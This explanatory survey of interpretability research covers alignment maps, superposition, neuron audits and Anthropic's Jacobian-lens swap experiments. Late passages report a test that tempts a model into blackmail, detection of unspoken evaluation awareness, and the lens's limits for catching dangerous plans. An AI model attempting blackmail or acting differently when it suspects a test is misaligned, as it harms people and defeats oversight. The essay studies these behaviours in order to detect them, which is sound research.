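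The hard part is finding what represents S. Suppose the network has two neurons, p = S + z and q = S − z, where z is the third number, and outputs p. In the first run p is 6 and q is 0, and in the second p is 15 and q is 3. Copying p from the second run into the first gives an output of 15, and copying q leaves it at 6, so neither gives the predicted 12. However, p + q is always 2S, and p − q is always 2z. If the researcher takes the sum, 18, from the second run and keeps the difference, 6, from the first, p becomes 12. The rule that translates the neurons into new quantities and back again is an *alignment map*. Distributed alignment search, which did well in the MIB benchmark, learns such maps automatically.

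Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible rule, however complicated, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs never produce identical activations in a layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

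The proof uses the fact that if every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can recover the inputs from them. The map can then compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and set the activations to values that make the network give that answer. The map would then be performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Researchers can learn such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues took the task of completing a sentence with the right name and perfectly matched an algorithm for it to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In trained models, simpler maps became good enough as training went on. Linear maps, like the one above, only add up multiples of activations, and their success stayed closer to what the model could do.

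### What researchers can do about it

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a quantity that a pretrained large language model both uses and represents non-linearly, though some small networks seem to have non-linear representations. Allowing only linear maps may therefore miss little in language models. But this restriction assumes part of what researchers want to discover, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

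Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. The neuron's activation, g, is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The model uses another quantity, n, to choose the verb, writing "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. For both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", n is −0.5, so the model correctly writes "is".

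Suppose a linear map treats g + n as one feature and g − n as another. The researcher takes g + n from the sentence about the woman, which is 0.5, and keeps g − n from the sentence about the man, which is −0.5. Converting back gives g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the model writes "are". This makes gender appear to control the verb, because the map has combined g, which only records gender, with n, which does control the verb. The same team found such *parasite features* in real language models, in tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Unlike the dormant pathways that Liu and Chen planted, these features rely on a direction that is active in normal use, so checking for unnatural activity may not reveal them.

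Another reply is to require that an explanation predict what happens with new inputs. This is probably the most useful check, because there is no reason to expect a map that merely memorises to work on inputs it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complicated maps for the name task on names absent from the maps' training data, most of the success disappeared. But the new inputs have to be different enough, since the same maps did very well on new sentences with familiar names.

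Researchers can also combine tests, since each test excludes only some rival explanations, as with the iodooctane experiment in chemistry. In the XOR example, checking for necessity as well as sufficiency would have revealed the duplicate. *Position* (2026) adds that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Researchers who use activation patching, for instance, assume that it does not switch on a dormant circuit, but they often don't state this in their papers.

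Finally, one can accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Many researchers mainly want to predict or control a network, and two explanations may serve them equally well. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree about the cases that matter. With all their circles intact, the network that averages its inputs and the one with ordinary attention both answer every question correctly. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in each, the averaging network failed completely at certain distances between the inputs, while the other's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Predicting how a damaged network will fail therefore requires knowing which of the two it is.

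## An image network: the car detector and the dispute over tangled neurons

Researchers could test the small arithmetic networks on every possible question. They cannot test an image network on every possible photograph, so it is easier to be wrong about how one works. InceptionV1, the image network with the curve detectors, also contains a car detector. In 2020 Olah and colleagues made a claim about what happens to the car detector's signal that influenced interpretability research for years. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of those colleagues, said the claim was a mistake.

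### The car circuit

One neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its main inputs come from three detectors in the previous layer, for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights depend on position, so windows excite the car neuron near the top of the region it covers, and wheels excite it near the bottom. This is a mechanism in the ordinary sense, with parts, activities and an arrangement. It implies that a picture with wheels above windows should excite the neuron less, which anyone can check.

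In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread over a group of neurons that mostly responded to dogs, rather than going mainly to another car neuron. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, so that later layers could recover it. They called this *superposition*.

The other famous example was the neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common and decided they did not. When a computer adjusted an image to excite the neuron as much as possible, the image showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

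### Storing four things in three neurons

To see how superposition could work, suppose that three neurons, d₁, d₂ and d₃, each respond to a different breed of dog, and that a car excites all three moderately. Two neurons in a later layer could then separate cars from dogs:

car = max(0, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − 4)

first breed = max(0, d₁ − d₂ − d₃)

| Picture | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | Car | First breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
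| A dog of the first breed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A car | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dogs of the first and second breeds | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows are correct, so with similar formulas for the other breeds, three neurons can store four features. In the third row, the network detects a car when two dogs appear together, and it misses the first breed. Superposition works well only if the features rarely occur together. Networks with many neurons can store many more features this way, because a space with many dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, and features stored in such directions interfere only slightly.

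A polysemantic neuron, such as the one for cats and cars, is not by itself evidence of superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways such neurons can arise. The simplest is that the features do not line up with the neurons. Suppose there are two features, with strengths c and r, and two neurons with activations c + r and c − r. Both neurons respond to both features, but half the sum of the activations is c and half the difference is r. The network has as many neurons as features, and the features do not interfere.

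The cat and car neuron alone was therefore weak evidence. The car circuit seemed much stronger evidence, because the network already had a neuron for cars and then apparently mixed that neuron's signal with signals for dogs. This suggested that the network was saving space.

### Why this led to sparse autoencoders

If networks use superposition, researchers will learn little by studying neurons one at a time. Cammarata explains that a network could combine unrelated features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers can infer almost nothing from which features share a neuron. They first have to separate the features, and they turned to sparse autoencoders to do this.

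A sparse autoencoder describes each set of activations as a sum of a few features from its long list, each with its own direction. Training reduces

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where λ sets how strongly the training favours short descriptions. In the example, a car produces the activations (2, 2, 2). The autoencoder could describe them as three breeds of dog, each with strength 2, for a total of 6. Or it could use one feature that points equally towards all three neurons. Its strength would be √(2² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.5. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has the lower total, so an autoencoder that sees enough cars will tend to learn a car feature.

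Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 itself. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that the autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family, and split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

But the autoencoder would learn the same car feature whether or not any later neuron used the combination. Finding such a feature shows that the activations contain information about cars, which is the first of Harding's three criteria for representation. It does not show that the network uses the information, which is the second.

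### Looking again in 2026

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped develop ways of studying single neurons while at OpenAI. Cammarata returned to the car circuit and found that no later part of the network uses the supposed hidden car signal. The network contains nothing like the neuron in the example that adds up d₁, d₂ and d₃.

The dog neurons also seem to have a simpler explanation. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, Cammarata's team ablated parts of the circuit, traced how signals passed through it, and concluded that these neurons detect whether something is symmetrical and directly facing the camera, as both a dog and a car can be. Leiphone adds that this signal continues into later circuits for both cars and dogs. This is compatible with Cammarata's finding if the later neurons use the signal as information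 about viewpoint rather than to recover "car".

The team also reinterpreted the cat and car neuron, which they now think detects V shapes. Leiphone reports that foxes' pointed faces, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The earlier pictures were misleading because the computer took shortcuts when searching for the most exciting image. It added whiskers and fur because the training photographs included a great many cats and dogs. This time the team kept the search closer to how the network responds to real photographs, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron most.

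The evidence about the dog neurons seems stronger, since it includes ablations. A clever observer can find something in common between almost any two things, and "V shape" might be one such case. Testing the neuron on plain drawings of a V, and on photographs of round-faced cats with prominent whiskers, would help. Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors with drawings in much the same way.

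Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, which made the layer a bigger problem than any single neuron. Cammarata blames the network's design, which made learning difficult in the later layers, and says that weak tools made those layers look even worse. When the team retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, they found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. This shows that a network can do the task without tangled neurons. It is less direct evidence about why the original was tangled, and "easy to interpret" is a looser standard than being able to predict when a neuron will fire.

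Another experiment tested superposition more directly. If networks combine unrelated features when they run out of neurons, making a network smaller should make its neurons harder to interpret. According to Leiphone, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable but covered broader categories. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors for different angles.

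That was an early layer, which detects mostly simple shapes and has fewer unrelated features to mix than a layer that recognises animals and vehicles. But Cammarata also trained versions of the whole improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the same pattern. A small network might have a single neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. If other researchers can reproduce this, it will be good evidence that image networks of this design do not use superposition when they have too few neurons to represent every feature separately.

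Not all image networks look so tidy. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an older network trained on the same kind of photographs, and found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that older designs are messier, and that even InceptionV1 has messy late layers when the team retrains it without the improvements. In that case, the title of the essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is too broad.

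### How the mistake lasted for six years

Olah and colleagues had been more careful with the curve detectors, where they checked how later neurons used the output. The corresponding test for the car signal would have been to look for a later neuron that recovered it. The hidden-car explanation required such a neuron, and apparently there was none.

The claim also depended on a single circuit. Cammarata writes that it was the only one the team showed, and "the only one I ever saw". Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that fits the description. Researchers often cited the example, but this added no evidence for the claim because they were all relying on the same observation.

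Much of the evidence also came from one tool, computer-generated pictures designed to excite the neurons. These pictures supported the reading of both the dog neurons and the cat and car neuron, so a fault in generating them could mislead researchers about both, just as a fault in preparing blood platelets could have produced false spots in every electron micrograph. The sparse autoencoders were a different tool, but they were not a good check on whether the network used the hidden signal, because they would have found it either way.

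Researchers also had no agreed way to measure superposition. In December 2025, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues wrote in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that principled methods were still lacking, and they proposed using sparse autoencoders. At least one other apparent example of superposition has failed on closer inspection. A small artificial network seemed to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports that the network's advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs and disappeared when researchers removed the mixing.

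This removes the best-known example of superposition, but the hypothesis may still be right about other networks or other parts of a network. Cammarata's replacement explanation, *recursive generalization*, needs the same scrutiny. It proposes that a neuron begins with one job and grows related ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

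This explanation could easily become impossible to refute, because enough intermediate steps can connect any two things. The best protection is to watch a neuron during training and see whether it acquires its functions in the proposed order. Cammarata reports doing this and finding the pattern everywhere so far. A stricter test would be to predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appears.

### Neurons in language models

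The essay's most important claims are about language models. According to Cammarata, an automated project at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Neurons in such models can have negative as well as positive activations, and each sign counts as a *neuron pole*. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

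These figures are not directly comparable. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. The results also depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this, thinks a single score is not very important, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire and include Cammarata, published a more systematic study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called "experts". They tested in three ways whether neurons are reasonable units to study.

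First, they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Weak activations therefore matter little, and an explanation can mostly leave them out. The result does not show that most of the neurons are useless, because different neurons are active for different tokens.

Second, they traced each neuron's input and output connections and grouped its activity by its role in the network. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

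Third, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested whether another model could use it to predict when the neuron would fire. The second model was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text. This is a fairly easy test. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" is too broad, but it would still do well because few random passages mention any state. Passages about Utah would be a better comparison.

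They also used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations, token by token. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting simulated activations in its place can undo some of that damage. The simulations undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. If at most 80 of 100 units of damage could be undone, the simulation would undo about 58. This result is more convincing than the 95 per cent figure, because a vague description would not give the right values at the right tokens. A model also used the descriptions to write text that excited the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

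Goodfire sells products based on interpretability, so it benefits if people believe that models are easy to understand. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was especially interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. These commercial interests make independent checks more valuable, but they are not a reason to dismiss the results.

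In one such check, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron fires had not mentioned John.

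Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts *at the same time* in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than saying each neuron has only one function, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. But it supports the same conclusion, and it comes from a different organisation using a different method. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

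### How many neurons an explanation needs

The group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined how the first of Goodfire's results changes with a model's size. They took 23 open models and allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9 per cent. They then measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models (models without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the *number* they needed rose:

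| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

They also found that Goodfire's figure is low partly because it excludes the model's *shared expert*, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the other active experts but did not ablate any of the shared expert, so they kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons overall. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them, which is still a small share.

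In two other mixtures of experts, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. A neuron that receives only one kind of token will seem specialised even if it would respond to many other kinds. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether the same is true of Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

These results do not show that neurons are tangled. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a token with a clear job for each, which would be consistent with Cammarata's main claim that unrelated things do not share neurons arbitrarily. But at ten words per neuron, a complete explanation of that token would be almost three million words long. Explanations of particular behaviours could be much shorter, and inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful.

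### Why some researchers are unimpressed

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises reactions that MIT Technology Review collected soon after the essay appeared. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it misleads the public about the field, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

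Potts responded to the essay before Goodfire published the more systematic study. That study makes "hunch" a less fair description of the claim about neurons, but it only partly addresses the complaint that the difficult problems remain. Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. A researcher can know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little about how they work together, just as Lazebnik's biologists could list every component in the radio but could not repair it. Cammarata agrees that the news is not a complete solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

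Nanda's judgement probably depends on what one wants from interpretability. If neurons work about as well as features from sparse autoencoders, as they did in one of the MIB benchmark's tests, researchers can avoid the expense of training a second network for each model, which is useful but doesn't let them do anything new.

### Where superposition might still occur

Superposition could also be common in one part of a language model and rare in another. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads this list and adds its results to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream but probably not in the neurons.

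One reason is that the stream has much less space. A model might have a stream of 4,000 numbers and 32 layers of 16,000 neurons each, so 512,000 neurons would have to communicate through those 4,000 numbers. Another reason is that superposition causes errors, like the two dogs that looked like a car, and these would build up if the neurons used it as well as the stream. A model could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks this would probably use more capacity than the superposition saved. Linsefors also notes that a Goodfire method for dividing a model's weights into working parts found fewer active parts in these layers than there are neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more parts than neurons.

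This argument applies to well-trained models that use nearly all their capacity, since a model with plenty of spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. It is also partly theoretical, and other researchers disagree with it. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues described neurons as polysemantic and attributed this to superposition. But they and Linsefors agree about the residual stream, where the misleading interference weights arise. Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, the weights between them could still suggest connections that the model does not use.

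## Language models: changing an intermediate thought and watching the answer change

Researchers study how a language model gets from a question to an answer by looking for the steps in between. If a model answers a question in two steps, changing the result of the first step should change the answer in a predictable way. Researchers at Anthropic have tried this with two methods, one from 2025 and one from July 2026.

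### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would first work out that the state is Texas. A language model might do the same, or it might only have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Texas and features for naming a capital together promoted "Austin", but the model also had a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

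They found the features by *circuit tracing*, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out in *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces the model's neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, the transcoder describes the residual stream with a few active features and uses them to predict what the neurons in that layer and all later layers would add. The researchers also fix the attention pattern at whatever it was when the original model read the prompt. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features:

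contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

If a Texas feature has an activation of 5 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 3 to that feature. A diagram of the largest contributions, called an *attribution graph*, shows a possible route from prompt to answer.

The graph describes an imperfect substitute for the model. The largest substitute in *Circuit Tracing* had the same most likely next token as the original model on only half of the prompts. To trace a single prompt, researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains. The output then matches the original, but the graph does not explain the parts they added back or why the model attended to one word rather than another.

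The substitute can also reach the right answer through different steps from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a small logical network whose workings were known, and found that they could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step connections. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features, and each feature can directly affect every later layer, so leaving out the middle step often reduces the training penalty. A graph of the Dallas prompt might therefore connect Dallas directly to Austin even if the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

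The researchers made the California change in Claude itself, so the result doesn't depend on the substitute model having the right route. But Dallas was one of their successes, and they reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen.

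### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) worked on the original model throughout. They looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. A direction for "spider" might be active while the model is using the idea of a spider, even if it never writes the word.

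To find these directions, they calculated how a very small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The stream contains thousands of numbers, and the table that gives the effect of each number on every other is called a *Jacobian*. They averaged this table over token positions and a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ at or after t

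Here h is the residual stream, t and t′ are token positions, and the fraction means the change in the final layer per unit of change in the earlier one. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which rescales the result and converts it into a score for every token:

scores = W × rescale(Jh)

W is the model's own table for converting the final layer into scores. The tokens with the highest scores are the *readout*, a short list of words the activation tends to make the model output.

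An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J and so treats directions as having the same meaning in every layer. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and in the final layer the first stands for "spider" and the second for "web". If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, an activation of (1, 3) in a middle layer becomes (3, 1) in the final layer. The Jacobian lens decodes the middle-layer activation as "spider", but the logit lens decodes it as "web".

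The averaging matters because the effect of an activation depends on the context. Strengthening "spider" might promote "eight" in a question about legs and "costume" in a text about Halloween. Averaging over many texts mostly removes these context-specific effects and leaves the shared one, a greater tendency to mention spiders.

Gurnee and colleagues call the activations built from a few of these directions the *J-space*. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The active directions often stand for things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, 21 reaches the top of the readout first, then 42 in a later layer, and finally 49.

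### From spider to ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout of the middle layers. That is only a correlation, so Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the spider direction for the ant direction. Let s and a be the two directions and r everything else in the activation. If the activation is

4s + 1a + r

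then the swap turns it into

1s + 4a + r

The model then answered 6. This is much more informative than just making the model err, because the experimenters could predict the new answer.

They repeated the experiment with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The expected new answer became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for different facts, such as the capital, language or continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did when they doubled the strength of the swap.

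Most of the failures involved concepts that were already weak in the readout. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. A failed swap might mean that the model reaches the answer another way, or that the direction for a single word captures only part of how the model represents the concept.

A successful swap could also mislead. If the spider direction overlapped with the direction for "8", and the ant direction with the direction for "6", the swap might insert the new answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by comparing the concept swap with a swap of the answers themselves at different layers. The concept swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

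They also tested whether other directions would have worked as well. They built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each separately:

| What they swapped | Prompts that gave the new answer |
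|---|---|
| The directions from the lens | 60% |
| The J-space part of the second representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, while holding the concept's J-space directions at their normal values | 6% |

The J-space part carried about 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest of the representation works mainly by re-creating the concept in the J-space at a later layer.

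Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks, so a readout alone is not enough to show that a concept is affecting what the model is currently doing.

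### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, which is a slight exaggeration when about 25 directions are usually active. Removing them from the widest range of layers in Sonnet 4.5 had these effects:

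| Little or no change | Worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Multi-step questions (accuracy near zero) |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets |
| Picking the odd one out | Answering trivia questions |

The model still wrote fluently. One could object that any damage to a model will affect harder tasks first. The best evidence against this is that, on a set of school maths problems, the damage did much less harm when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer the same problems directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have kept in the J-space. But writing out the working also makes a problem easier, so this result does not completely answer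 the objection.

It is also unclear what the affected tasks have in common. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing, and Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve it. But the model got worse at trivia questions, many of which seem to require little more than recalling a simple fact. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

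### What the lens can miss

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A fragment such as "photo" could belong to several words, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photoperiodism". The readout is also only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear in it without showing how the model relates them.

Some readouts make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

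The researchers don't recommend relying on the lens alone to detect dangerous plans, because a plan may involve a concept with no single-token name, and a model that has practised some kind of misbehaviour often enough might carry it out automatically, without using the J-space.

They did find the lens useful in a test that tempts a model to blackmail someone. Early in the prompt, the readout for Sonnet 4.5 included "fake" and "fictional". With the directions for such words removed, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Neel Nanda points out in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the silent representation from the effect of what the model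 writes.

### What neuroscientists and philosophers made of it

Gurnee and colleagues chose many of their experiments with *global workspace theory* in mind. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, plus a limited workspace whose contents are available to all of them. At Anthropic's invitation, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, responded in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They were enthusiastic, and wrote that swapping the contents of a workspace "remains a dream for neuroscientists". The swaps cannot show whether any of this makes a model conscious.

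Anthropic also ran some of the new tests that Dehaene and Naccache suggested. In one, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was then told to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the France direction from the earlier workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but it also named France about five times as often when told to name a different country. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. The same word can therefore have different roles at different depths, which a single swap across many layers would hide.

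In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues concluded that there is strong evidence that some representations have a special role, but weaker evidence that they form a unified system. They argue that the lens picks out directions with a large influence on later words, so it is less surprising that these directions affect many other parts of the model. The representations might still have these effects through unrelated mechanisms. This seems a fair criticism of the word "workspace", but it doesn't undermine the results of the swap experiments.

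### Attempts to repeat the results

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Asking the model to keep a concept in mind while it copies a text | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Successful |
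| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda says that experimental mistakes or the model's weaker abilities could explain the last two results. The result for two-step questions matters more here because it means the spider experiment's main control did not replicate in Qwen. The model's directions for France and Paris may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, and still finds the overall evidence from Claude overwhelming. But until someone repeats the experiment with harder questions, the claim that the swap changes a separate intermediate step rests mostly on evidence from Anthropic's own models.

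Other tests have also had mixed results. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. Asking Claude about a property of a text, such as its tense, brought the property into the readout, but asking the looped models made no difference. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on the model Minerva-7B. At every depth, the Jacobian lens found more of the words that the model was suppressing, but in the main comparison the lenses disagreed on only four cases. All four favoured the Jacobian lens, but if neither lens were better, all four would still favour the same lens about one time in eight.

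The lens has not yet proved reliable for detecting what a model leaves unsaid. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used it to predict whether a model would produce a marker showing that it had recognised a test. With Anthropic's original list of words, the lens had a median score of 0.53 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A longer list raised the median to 0.72. A reader who commented on Nanda's review used the lens to try to detect when another model was silently following a hint. It scored 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a simple method based on word counts, and the difference was smaller than the reader had required in advance. Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

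The method is at least easy for others to check. Nanda reports that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand, and a *Jacobian lens* collection on the website Hugging Face provides ready-made lenses for open models. Researchers have also applied the method beyond text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models arrange their directions in roughly the same pattern, apart from a rotation. This finding gives some support to Olah and colleagues' idea of universality, though it concerns representations rather than circuits.

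### Improving the lens

Two later versions address weaknesses of the original. One weakness is that averaging can hide an effect. If a direction makes the word "bank" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the effects average to zero and the lens does not detect them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the *J++-lens*, which sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, calculates an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these averages with adjustable weights.

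The other version, *R-lens*, is meant to improve readouts from early layers. It produces far fewer incoherent words there, and sometimes finds concepts that the original lens never does. Ablating its directions for intermediate concepts also affects the model more than ablating the original lens's directions for them. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the noise in the early layers came from the lens or from the model. These results suggest that at least some of it came from the lens. If so, the boundary that Gurnee and colleagues drew at about a third of the way through the model may need to move.

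### What a successful swap shows

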